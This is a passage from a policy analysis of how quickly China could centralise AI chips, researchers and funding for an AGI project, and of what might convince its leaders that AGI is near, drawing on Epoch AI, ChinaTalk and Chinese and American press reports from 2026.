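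These figures are less impressive by American standards. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that xAI's Grok 3, then the largest known training run, used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Pooling 300,000 Ascends would therefore get China to about where the American frontier was in early 2025. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, if Horinger is 7 percent of its size. At the 40 percent utilisation that Berg and Ho assume for American clusters, it could do 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, almost as much as every AI chip in China working together without interruption.

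Cunningham says the final training run may also use only a fifth or less of a project's compute, with the rest going to experiments, smaller models and later training. At a fifth, a laboratory that used 300,000 chips for a 100-day final run would need all of them for about 500 days in total. He estimates that a laboratory could develop a model on the scale of K3 with 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newer 950-series chips if it had them for much of a year. This is well within China's means, but K3 trails the best American models.

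Berg and Ho also estimated what a US national project could achieve. They assumed that the government would consolidate private compute and spend about the same share of the economy as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, or $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the project could have 27 million H100e and complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the same assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, all 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate, including the rented compute, could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth as much.

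Even this may overstate China's position, because Berg and Ho's figure now looks low. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022. If it receives the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, it will have passed 27 million H100e by about the end of 2026, a year ahead of their schedule and without a national project.

Berg and Ho found that consolidating compute, without adding chips, would give the largest American project four or five times as much and bring progress forward by about a year. China might gain more from consolidation, since its compute is more fragmented. But if a Chinese push led Washington to consolidate too, the compute ratio between the two countries' largest projects could stay about the same.

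### The claim that Beijing could centralise at will

The idea that Xi could order all of China's chips into one place became popular after a 2024 podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked two semiconductor analysts what Xi would do if he believed in scaling, the view that ever larger training runs lead to much better AI. One of them, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said Xi would have to centralise compute. He said China was still receiving more than a million Nvidia chips a year, mostly H20s, but no Chinese company was known to have a cluster of 100,000. He argued that the state could put a million H20s in one data centre and build a site with a gigawatt of power in about six months, perhaps near the Three Gorges Dam. Outsiders might not notice, he said, because a single Chinese aluminium smelter used more than five gigawatts.

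Jon Y, who makes videos about the industry under the name Asianometry, replied that such a huge project would attract attention and perhaps sabotage. He also worried that the state would put a bureaucrat in charge and create a single point of failure. Dylan Patel conceded that centralisation might crush independent companies like DeepSeek, and that research would suffer if fewer teams could try their own ideas.

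He was broadly right about the scale at the time. A million H20s can do about as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, and Epoch AI records that the largest AI data centre in the world, which was American, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. By pooling its H20s, China could have had a cluster of similar scale, though the H20 is poorly suited to training.

The same order would achieve much less now. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. To match Colossus 2 in raw computing power, Beijing would need about two-thirds of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted in China, or more than two-fifths of the total including Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A comment in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, calculated that Huawei's stockpile of imported parts was enough for about 1.1 million Ascend chips. Combined in one system, those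 chips would match a single American site, OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, as planned for summer 2026.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from April 2025, China centralises its compute in mid-2026. The country's leader commits to AI, begins to nationalise research and builds a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. A fictional company, DeepCent, leads a collective of laboratories that soon has almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the Tianwan site.

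The scenario gave China about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 10 percent. As far as public information shows, the centralisation has not happened. In a leaked talk to investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said his company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, around 1 percent of what Huawei expects to ship this year. Meituan trained its model on its own cluster. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion contract with CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and Tencent has a long-term deal with the same supplier. Companies would have less reason to compete for memory if they expected the state to distribute the chips.

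DeepSeek's next project comes closer to the scenario. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. This is half the number of 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models, and a very large order by one company is still far from a national pool.

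Another participant in the LessWrong discussion complained that the scenario's compute forecast almost ignored Chinese chip production. Someone apparently on the scenario's team replied that Huawei's new system was still about half as cost-efficient as American ones and that US companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. They also thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

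### Imports and new data centres

Beijing could obtain more compute fairly quickly by lifting its own limits on buying Nvidia's H200, which cause part of the current shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this purchase would also more than double the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks China has access to.

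China loses speed by keeping out Nvidia's H200 chips, but Huawei gets a chance to improve its software. Nvidia's software improved over many years because leading laboratories kept finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. They have much less reason to do so when they can buy Nvidia chips, which they still prefer. Each H200 that Beijing keeps out therefore helps Huawei a little, because Huawei keeps a customer who then has to report what doesn't work.

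Beijing could drop the limits without any new technology, but it doesn't control US export permission or Nvidia's supply. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count because their regulatory status was unresolved. Washington could withdraw permission if it saw China stocking up for an AGI project, which gives Beijing a reason to buy before announcing anything. Three million chips would also be a large order for Nvidia to fill during a global memory shortage.

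China still needs buildings to house imported chips. At the Horinger campus, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025. Two more were running by August 2026. Epoch AI finds that the buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. It expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

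A crash programme could go faster. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally have been very impressive. China could convert existing industrial sites or fill half-empty data centres. Horinger's pace is that of a large commercial project, not a national emergency, so two years seems normal and six months seems possible if the chips are ready.

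Electricity probably would not stop China from concentrating its computing power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy, but well behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Huawei's chips use a lot of power. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, compared with about 1.3 for an actual H100 in a standard server. Even so, running all the compute in China at Horinger's rate would take about 3.8 gigawatts, less than the aluminium smelter in Dylan Patel's example. The hard part would be bringing that much power to one place, which Chinese grid companies have plenty of experience doing.

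Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems that join 8,192 chips, and The Straits Times reports that clusters could soon contain up to 100,000. Epoch AI explains that nearby chips in these systems have strong links, while data for distant ones has to pass through shared parts of the network that may be congested. Software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works. RTTNews' *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) cites an analyst who noticed that a newly announced 4,096-chip system looks smaller than one Huawei had outlined before.

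The record for the largest data centre will also have risen by the time China finishes any cluster that takes two years to build. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in that time. A Chinese site planned to match Colossus 2 would then open with less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest American one.

### Chip factories, memory and lithography

China could make many more chips over several years, but the first constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies imported and stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make this year use Chinese HBM. The rest depend on the stockpile, smuggling or slower memory.

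Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will expand its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would rise to 11 percent of Nvidia's.

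By 2028 the chips themselves will be a bigger part of the problem. The best process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. To do better, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes in volume and which export controls keep out of China. SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and has to print each layer in several passes, which is slow and wastes more chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

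In 2024 Dylan Patel emphasised how quickly China could move. By early 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he talked more about how long its chip industry would take. All of China's capacity for 7- and 14-nanometre chips still used ASML's DUV machines. Patel was sure that China would have a fully domestic DUV machine by 2030. He thought it would also have working EUV machines by then, but would not yet be able to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production. Patel guessed that China might make about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, compared with ASML's hundreds, but called this a shot in the dark.

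Patel also expected the gap between American and Chinese laboratories to widen. OpenAI and Anthropic each had about two gigawatts of compute in early 2026, and he thought each would have ten by the end of 2027. Chinese laboratories were growing far more slowly. If AI brought large returns within the next few years, he expected the United States to pull away. If those returns took until 2035, or if American companies had overspent, he saw no reason China could not catch up or even take the lead, with a complete supply chain of its own.

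In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030, China's memory makers expand to 2 million wafers a month and devote 30 percent of that to HBM, which would allow Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but still less than Nvidia is likely to produce in 2026.

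## How quickly could China redirect researchers, companies and money?

Several of China's best laboratories already say they are trying to build AGI, so Beijing would not have to persuade them to pursue it. It would have to decide which to back, how to get them more good researchers, and how much control to demand in return.

### Laboratories that already want AGI

DeepSeek is the most single-minded about AGI. In a leaked talk to investors in May 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company works only on what he sees as the main path to AGI, and treats its chatbot and business services as by-products. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, report that one of DeepSeek's investors confirmed the transcript was genuine. Liang described progress as a staircase, with reasoning models as the first step and agents as the current one. The next is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning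 after its training ends. He thinks a model that could do this could also research and build its own successor, and that capable robots would come only afterwards. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, he gave no date.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has similar plans. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, though he warns that it would create new risks for human oversight. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the company said in September 2026 that about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system". Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

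Tencent and Alibaba are more divided between AGI and their existing businesses. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI in 2025, said at an event Tencent held with local authorities in Beijing that he wanted to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, NDTV reports. In the same discussion, he suggested that China's advantage may lie in smaller, cheaper models for everyday tasks. Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal, but in May 2026 the company announced that its AI work had moved past the initial investment phase into "full-scale commercialisation". At both companies, AGI work competes with a large existing business for chips and staff.

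Chinese laboratories have also become more open about self-improvement. Qian found that MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and that the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed its system had discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, but in September researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a roadmap that used the term. Its five stages range from an AI that carries out improvements designed by engineers to one that keeps refining the methods of improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Yao was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea".

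Current practice is more modest than the roadmap. 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026) concludes that no Chinese laboratory dares to let a model alter its own weights, while all of them are automating the tools used to build models. MiniMax's figure is self-reported, and an AI that writes 80 percent of the code may be doing much less than 80 percent of the research. Still, after a pivot these companies would need more of what they already ask for, rather than new goals or research plans.

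### Could the state institutes switch to large models?

Much of the AGI research that the state funds follows a different theory from the one behind large language models. Song-Chun Zhu's institute, BIGAI, works on "small data, big tasks", the idea that an AI should learn as a child does, by acting in the world, rather than by training on most of the internet.

Wuhan is the largest trial of this approach. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two programmes in the same development zone. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a platform to spread AI through the city's industry. A year later Peking University set up an institute there with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute has built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that its developers say contains millions of people. They want city officials to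 use it to test policies and monitor the movement of crowds, and they expect the AI to become more general as it learns from this activity.

Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as a step towards AGI for the whole country. They have good evidence from the institutes' own websites and speeches that the developers intend this, but much weaker evidence that the approach works. A simulator that predicts crowds would be useful to a city government even if it never became generally intelligent.

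Some of this work could move to large models quickly. The Institute of Automation already has one, Zidong Taichu, with a claimed 100 billion parameters. It developed the model with Huawei, so its engineers have experience with Chinese chips. People who have built a virtual city could probably also build the simulated environments that AI agents need to learn by trial and error. The brain-inspired research would be the hardest to convert, because a neuroscientist ordered to switch would first have to learn how to manage a training run on 100,000 chips.

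The institutes would bring little computing power. The Wuhan centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had a capacity of 400 petaflops in late 2024, or about 400 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), an unofficial text of Liang's talk, puts DeepSeek's compute at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series equivalents, or about 50 times the Wuhan centre's capacity.

China also has a reason to leave the institutes alone. Zhu's theory would look much less relevant if American laboratories reached AGI with large language models, but if those models stalled, China would benefit from having kept some researchers working on other approaches. Liang considers world models, which predict how the physical world will respond to an action, irrelevant to higher intelligence, and expects a self-improving AI to solve robotics later. If the government forced him and Zhu into one programme, it would first have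 to settle a scientific disagreement that it is badly placed to judge.

### Moving researchers

Companies can recruit a few key people from abroad within months. Besides Yao, NDTV lists Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind to lead research at ByteDance's Seed laboratory in early 2025, and Hao Zhou, who also left Google DeepMind, to work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Uncertainty about American immigration policy has helped Chinese companies recruit. Such recruits are valuable because they know about failed experiments that were never published.

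Companies also hire researchers away from one another. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Liang first sought outside money after rivals began to poach his staff, so that he could offer employees shares. Luo Fuli, for example, left to lead Xiaomi's model team. This competition already moves people towards frontier work without any order from Beijing, but it also spreads them across more laboratories.

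Liang isn't very worried about the supply of talent. He told investors that talent shortages in new industries usually ease within two or three years and that this one has already eased a great deal. He attributes differences in talent between China and the United States largely to compute, since researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao raises a different worry, that few Chinese researchers want to spend years on a problem such as continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. He says they can usually work out a method within months once somebody has shown that it is possible. If he is right, China could redirect its researchers much more effectively towards an AGI that American companies had already built than towards one that nobody had built. More money would not necessarily help,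 because he blames the business environment and culture as well as the economy.

Beijing's strongest existing control is over who may leave. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By September they had also begun to require approval for some executives' spouses and children (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). New exit-ban rules that took effect on 15 September cover people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

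These limits keep knowledge in China, but they don't move anyone to a different project, and they may make recruitment harder. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, said that China had done very well at bringing researchers home but that these might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese researcher in California who might have tried a job in Hangzhou for two years now has to consider whether she could leave again. Engineers in China who want an international career have a reason to go early, before they become important enough to be put on the list. The limits would therefore help China most in a short race, because the people it needs are already there. They would do more damage over a decade.

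Secondment, in which researchers join a shared project but stay with their employer, would be a milder way to concentrate people. China has institutions that could host such a project, such as Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded in 2017. American Affairs describes the lab as a model that other cities have followed. Companies could send engineers within weeks, but they would have strong reasons to keep their best ones and to tell those they send not to reveal the methods that give the company its advantage.

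A forced merger would solve that problem but create worse ones. Making two rival teams work well together is much harder than stopping companies from doing things, which Beijing has shown it can do. When Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal, and Chinese authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China.

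DeepSeek has an unusual amount to lose from joining a secret national project. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the company's researchers may spend at most half their time on assigned projects, choose their own work for the rest, and rarely work overtime. Liang believes good ideas need this freedom. In ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he says the stability of his team is the one thing he cannot compromise on, and that releasing models openly gives staff a sense of achievement and holds them together. Officials could keep the researchers in the country but couldn't force them to have good ideas, and a secret project would immediately end the open releases and probably much of the freedom.

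Competition would suffer too, though perhaps less than expected. Liang thinks China wastes resources by having too many companies build general models, and he expects about four to survive, two large and two small. Beijing could speed up this consolidation by withholding chips and subsidies from the weakest laboratories, whose researchers would then look for jobs at the strongest. That would be slower than a merger, but researchers would choose their new teams.

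### Moving money

Private investors have recently moved money faster than the state has. In early April 2026, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking $300 million. By June it had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about $3 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In November, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reported a second round of roughly 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). Together, the two rounds are about two and a half times the 60 billion yuan the government used to seed its national AI investment fund.

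That fund put only about $150 million into the first round, or 2 percent of the total, although Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* says that the fund had once planned to lead. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, it was the only new investor to receive voting rights. These can't amount to much in a company that Liang controls, but they could help the state ask for more later. It is unclear who wanted the smaller stake, though Liang may have. Interfax's *Основатель стартапа DeepSeek отказался от прихода инвесторов в капитал компании* reports that he was already wary of state-linked investors in early 2025 because he feared ties to Beijing would make it harder to spread his models abroad.

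State banks could provide far larger sums. The Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme combines equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Loans are better suited to data centres, which a bank can value and seize, than to research that may fail. The bank did offer DeepSeek a cheap loan in early 2025, so it is willing to deal with a laboratory that wants AGI. To pay for an AGI project, Beijing would probably have to tell its banks that they would not be blamed for losses. That would be nearly the opposite of Beijing's October 2026 warning about blind investment.

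Guidance funds, through which governments invest in favoured industries and try to attract private money, are better suited to risky investments. But they tie up money locally, because provinces that match national funding want companies and jobs in return. Hangzhou alone is planning a $13 billion fund for AI. If Beijing wanted all of these funds to back one laboratory, most provinces would be paying for companies and jobs elsewhere.

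The government may be able to act fastest through state-owned telecom companies. China Mobile and China Telecom already run computing centres, and the government can direct their investment without persuading private shareholders. They could buy chips and reserve them for a chosen laboratory without the cost appearing in an AGI budget.

Government procurement funds AI developers less than it appears to. After DeepSeek released R1, many government bodies connected it to their internal systems, but R1 is an open-weight model, so the company earned nothing from those that ran their own copies. To fund DeepSeek through procurement, officials would have to pay for its online service or commission new models. Beijing city's computing vouchers repay 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent of the cost of foreign compute, which helps Huawei sell chips but doesn't favour AGI projects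 over other uses, such as customer-service bots.

Announced sums say little about how much money has moved, as the best-known examples show.

| Money | Announced | Known progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan over five years, January 2025 | No total for lending found |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan over three years, early 2025 | Initial investment phase declared over in May 2026; total spent unclear |
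| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan, with provincial matching | About 1 billion yuan invested in DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek | Two rounds, about 150 billion yuan | Raised, mostly unspent as far as anyone outside knows |
| Zhipu | $5 billion, September 2026 | About 60 percent set aside for new models and self-training |

If both spread their promised money evenly over time, the Bank of China would have provided about 370 billion yuan by November 2026, and Alibaba would have spent about 220 billion. Neither promise was for AGI alone. Alibaba's covers data centres that it rents to customers, and ChinaTalk calculated that it exceeded the company's capital spending over the previous ten years. A pivot could redirect the unspent money and some of the data centres, but the full 1.38 trillion yuan from the two promises would not be new money for AGI.

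More money would not help much without chips. Liang told investors in May that 50 billion yuan would not be enough for DeepSeek to train a model as large as the world's biggest. He estimated that the training would need 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting any used for research. If they cost about as much for the same computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus, those chips and their buildings would come to about 75 billion yuan. DeepSeek's first funding round would not have covered that, but its two rounds together would, with half the money left over. So by November it could probably pay for such a cluster, if it could get enough chips.

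### One laboratory, a consortium or many competitors

Beijing could organise a push for AGI by creating one national laboratory, building a consortium around a leading company, or giving more money to laboratories that keep competing. The times in this comparison are rough guesses, because China has no close precedent for merging AI laboratories.

| Form | Time to get working | Secrecy | Likely performance |
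|---|---|---|---|
| One national laboratory | A year or more | Best, once staff have moved | Strong if the method is known; weak if it has to be discovered |
| Consortium around a leading company | Three to six months | Moderate; partners learn a lot | Strong if the leader keeps its team and rivals really share chips |
| Subsidised competition | Almost none | Poor; staff move and companies publish | Good at finding and spreading ideas; no team gets enough chips |

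A national laboratory would appeal to a leadership that worried most about leaks. It could combine chips that companies now keep apart, but it would lose months while teams argued over software, pay and whose model to develop. It would also commit everything to one research plan, which might be acceptable if an American company had already shown what worked. But if the next step is continual learning, and nobody knows how to do it, five teams with different ideas seem more likely to find the answer than one team five times as large.

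A consortium would avoid some of this disruption. DeepSeek or another leader would keep its staff and methods, Huawei would supply chips, the telecom companies would build and run the data centres, and universities would contribute researchers. Tencent is already one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, and Huawei already works with DeepSeek on software. But Alibaba and ByteDance would be giving scarce chips to a competitor. They would expect access to its best models in return, which would make those models hard to keep secret. Liang would also be reluctant to lead. In ChinaTalk's view, he accepts something of a national-champion role but doesn't want to be openly part of "China, Inc."

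Recent practice fits subsidised competition best. Local governments pay for computing vouchers, private investors choose which companies to back, and the national AI fund accepted a small stake in the country's most famous laboratory. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* relays a Bloomberg report that officials have begun to treat frontier developers as national assets to nurture, protect and eventually turn into exporters, as they once did with steelworks and shipyards. This policy for building an industry works well with several companies.

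Beijing overrides competition when it wants to. Under a 2022 national plan called Eastern Data, Western Computing, it assigned data centres to eight hubs instead of letting every province bid for them, and sent computing work from the rich coast to inland provinces with cheap power. It now also decides centrally whether leading researchers may travel. If it wanted faster progress towards AGI, forming a consortium would require the least change, since officials could give one company first claim on new chips without moving its researchers.

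## What would convince Chinese leaders that AGI was close?

Chinese leaders have little reason to give one company priority access to new chips, or to merge rival laboratories, unless they believe AGI is close. Politburo members would probably form that belief from the advice of scientists, company executives and security officials rather than from using the models themselves. These advisers have their own interests and often disagree.

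### How the belief could reach the top

The most visible channel is the Politburo study session, where specialists brief the leadership and Xi gives a speech. Yu notes that Xi has chaired two on AI, and on 30 January 2026 the Politburo held one on future industries. Official media usually publish a short summary at once, but the full speech can take much longer to appear. Qiushi (2026) printed Xi's January speech four months later, on 1 June. The leadership chooses the subjects, so a session is more likely to spread a view that Xi already holds than to give him a new one.

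Scientists would probably have to persuade Xi earlier and in private, and they disagree with one another. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, sits on the national advisory committee for AI strategy. TASS reported that he told a Hong Kong forum late in 2026 that development comes first and that fear alone is no reason to restrict it. He would limit only systems that can go beyond their design or change their own goals.

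Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is much more worried. In a dialogue that People's Daily (2026) printed in January, he argued that today's methods of teaching models human values would probably fail with superintelligence, and that it was better to slow down a little than to rush. China Daily later published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. In July he told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction (Guancha, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). These warnings are about what superintelligence could do, not when it will arrive.

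Some advisers also hear American views directly. Tsinghua University's security centre has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with Brookings since October 2019, according to its report *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). In April 2026 two prominent Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, met Western colleagues in London and signed a joint warning, described in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories expected groups with little technical skill to be able to use some of the hacking methods of states within a year. Chinese leaders could therefore find expert support for either alarm or reassurance.

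Company heads understand the models better than most academics, but officials know that a founder who tells the premier AGI is two years away is usually also asking for chips. Chinese laboratories may also see the evidence late. In an article carried by Mint, the Wall Street Journal reported that some engineers at top Chinese laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem, because their own models still trail by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things.

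The Ministry of State Security could fill this gap if it knew what American laboratories had built but not released. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much it knows. A stolen research memo would probably persuade officials more than a public essay by the same scientist, because the scientist would not have written it for investors or for Beijing, but its forecasts could still be wrong. The ministry's officers look for threats to the Party and the state, so they are likely to notice a model that can break into a power grid well before one that is broadly capable.

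Much of the relevant material is public and has been reported in China, so if China's leaders doubt that AGI is close, a lack of news coverage isn't the reason. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on "alien minds", in which he admitted that no lab had solved the problem of monitoring and controlling such systems. Within four days, Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) gave Chinese readers a long and respectful account of it. The same week the Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, relayed warnings from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026).

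### Why American warnings are easy to discount

American executives have obvious reasons to exaggerate how close AGI is. A company that seems close can raise more money, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in the autumn of 2026 while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI had outpaced its safeguards. Brasil 247's *Precisamos de um novo Tratado de Nerchinsk para a governança da IA?*, a column written from a Chinese standpoint, calls the American talk of existential danger a commercial strategy for dominating the rules. The column is weak evidence of what officials think.

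Amodei also gave Beijing a political reason to distrust his warning. In the essay proposing a slowdown, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep its limits on chip exports, which Beijing sees as a way to hold China back.

If American executives are exaggerating to sell their products, their models are probably less capable than they claim, but if they are trying to preserve a lead, that lead must be worth preserving. Chinese state media have mostly accused them of the latter, which is compatible with believing that AGI is near. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's proposal is therefore weak evidence of what it thinks of his forecast.

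Party theorists have a more philosophical objection. Yang Jianlei (2026), in a Party theory magazine, described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and warned that mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgement. Zhang Min (2026), a professor of Marxism at Jilin University, argued in Guangming Daily that AI's apparent autonomy depends on human programs, human data and goals that organisations set for it. In July, Qiushi published Wen Ping's (2026) article *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*.

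This objection is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the usual definition of AGI concerns how many tasks a machine can do, not whether it has a mind. A system could outperform people at nearly everything and still count as a tool in Marxist theory. Yang himself complains that Chinese researchers are used to improving on approaches that others pioneered, and he calls the move from following to leading a key problem. But he also hopes that China can escape the Western habit of piling up computing power, so he would probably not propose a giant training run.

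Some American evidence is harder to dismiss than an executive's forecast. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share listing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies are legally liable for misleading investors in such filings, so the disclosure is more credible than a blog post, although lawyers also tend to disclose even unlikely risks. Mathematical results are more convincing still, because Chinese mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company. The same month, an Anthropic mathematician said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the claim was still unverified when Meta's AI chief declared that superintelligence was arriving. If the proof holds, it will be more convincing to Chinese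 leaders than his declaration.

### What might change their minds

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, spent two weeks in China asking people what might get the country to take AGI seriously. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if the stated aim was American dominance.

A US government project is a plausible trigger because it would be expensive and easy to see, and because Chinese leaders have responded to American state power before. On Todd's evidence, Americans who want a national project to stay ahead might provoke the Chinese effort they fear. But that evidence is one suggestion from an informal set of conversations, and the precedents are mixed. American nuclear threats led China to build the bomb, but Reagan's missile shield led only to the broad 863 Program. A US project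 would also show only that Washington believed in AGI. Chinese leaders could conclude that Washington was wrong and still feel they had to respond, just as governments sometimes buy weapons because a rival has them, even if they doubt the weapons will work.

A striking cyber or military capability would get attention faster, because it would threaten something that China's leaders already want to protect. They would also hear about it from the army and the security services, which wouldn't first have to settle what counts as AGI. But it probably wouldn't convince them that AGI was close. If a model found flaws in Chinese software, Beijing would have reason to repair the software and build a similar model, but it could do both while still thinking that AGI was decades away.

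The war between the United States, Israel and Iran illustrates how a military shock can strengthen the case for applying existing AI rather than developing more advanced systems. In April 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in Qiushi that the conflict had demonstrated AI's tremendous impact on future warfare. Trivium China (2026) read the article as a sign that the war had badly frightened Beijing. Yet American planners reportedly used a version of Claude that was 20 months old, so a Chinese general could reasonably conclude that his forces need to use the AI they already have.

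Zhang Xicheng (2026) drew roughly that conclusion in the Chinese army's newspaper on 25 November. He compared preparing for AI warfare to a quiz in which the first to press the buzzer gets to answer, and warned that a force that was even slightly slow would find it hard to catch up. Yu Xiaohui, by contrast, is confident that followers can draw level within a cycle or two. But Zhang recommended better training, connected data and officers who understand algorithms, and specifically warned against concentrating on single technical breakthroughs.

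Evidence that AI was automating AI research should matter most to a fast follower, because it would undermine the assumption that a few months' delay does little harm. The best public evidence so far is a November 2026 study conducted inside Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. It found that, as of October, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If other American laboratories sped up as much and Chinese ones did not, a lag of four to eight months would amount to eight to sixteen months of progress at the old pace.

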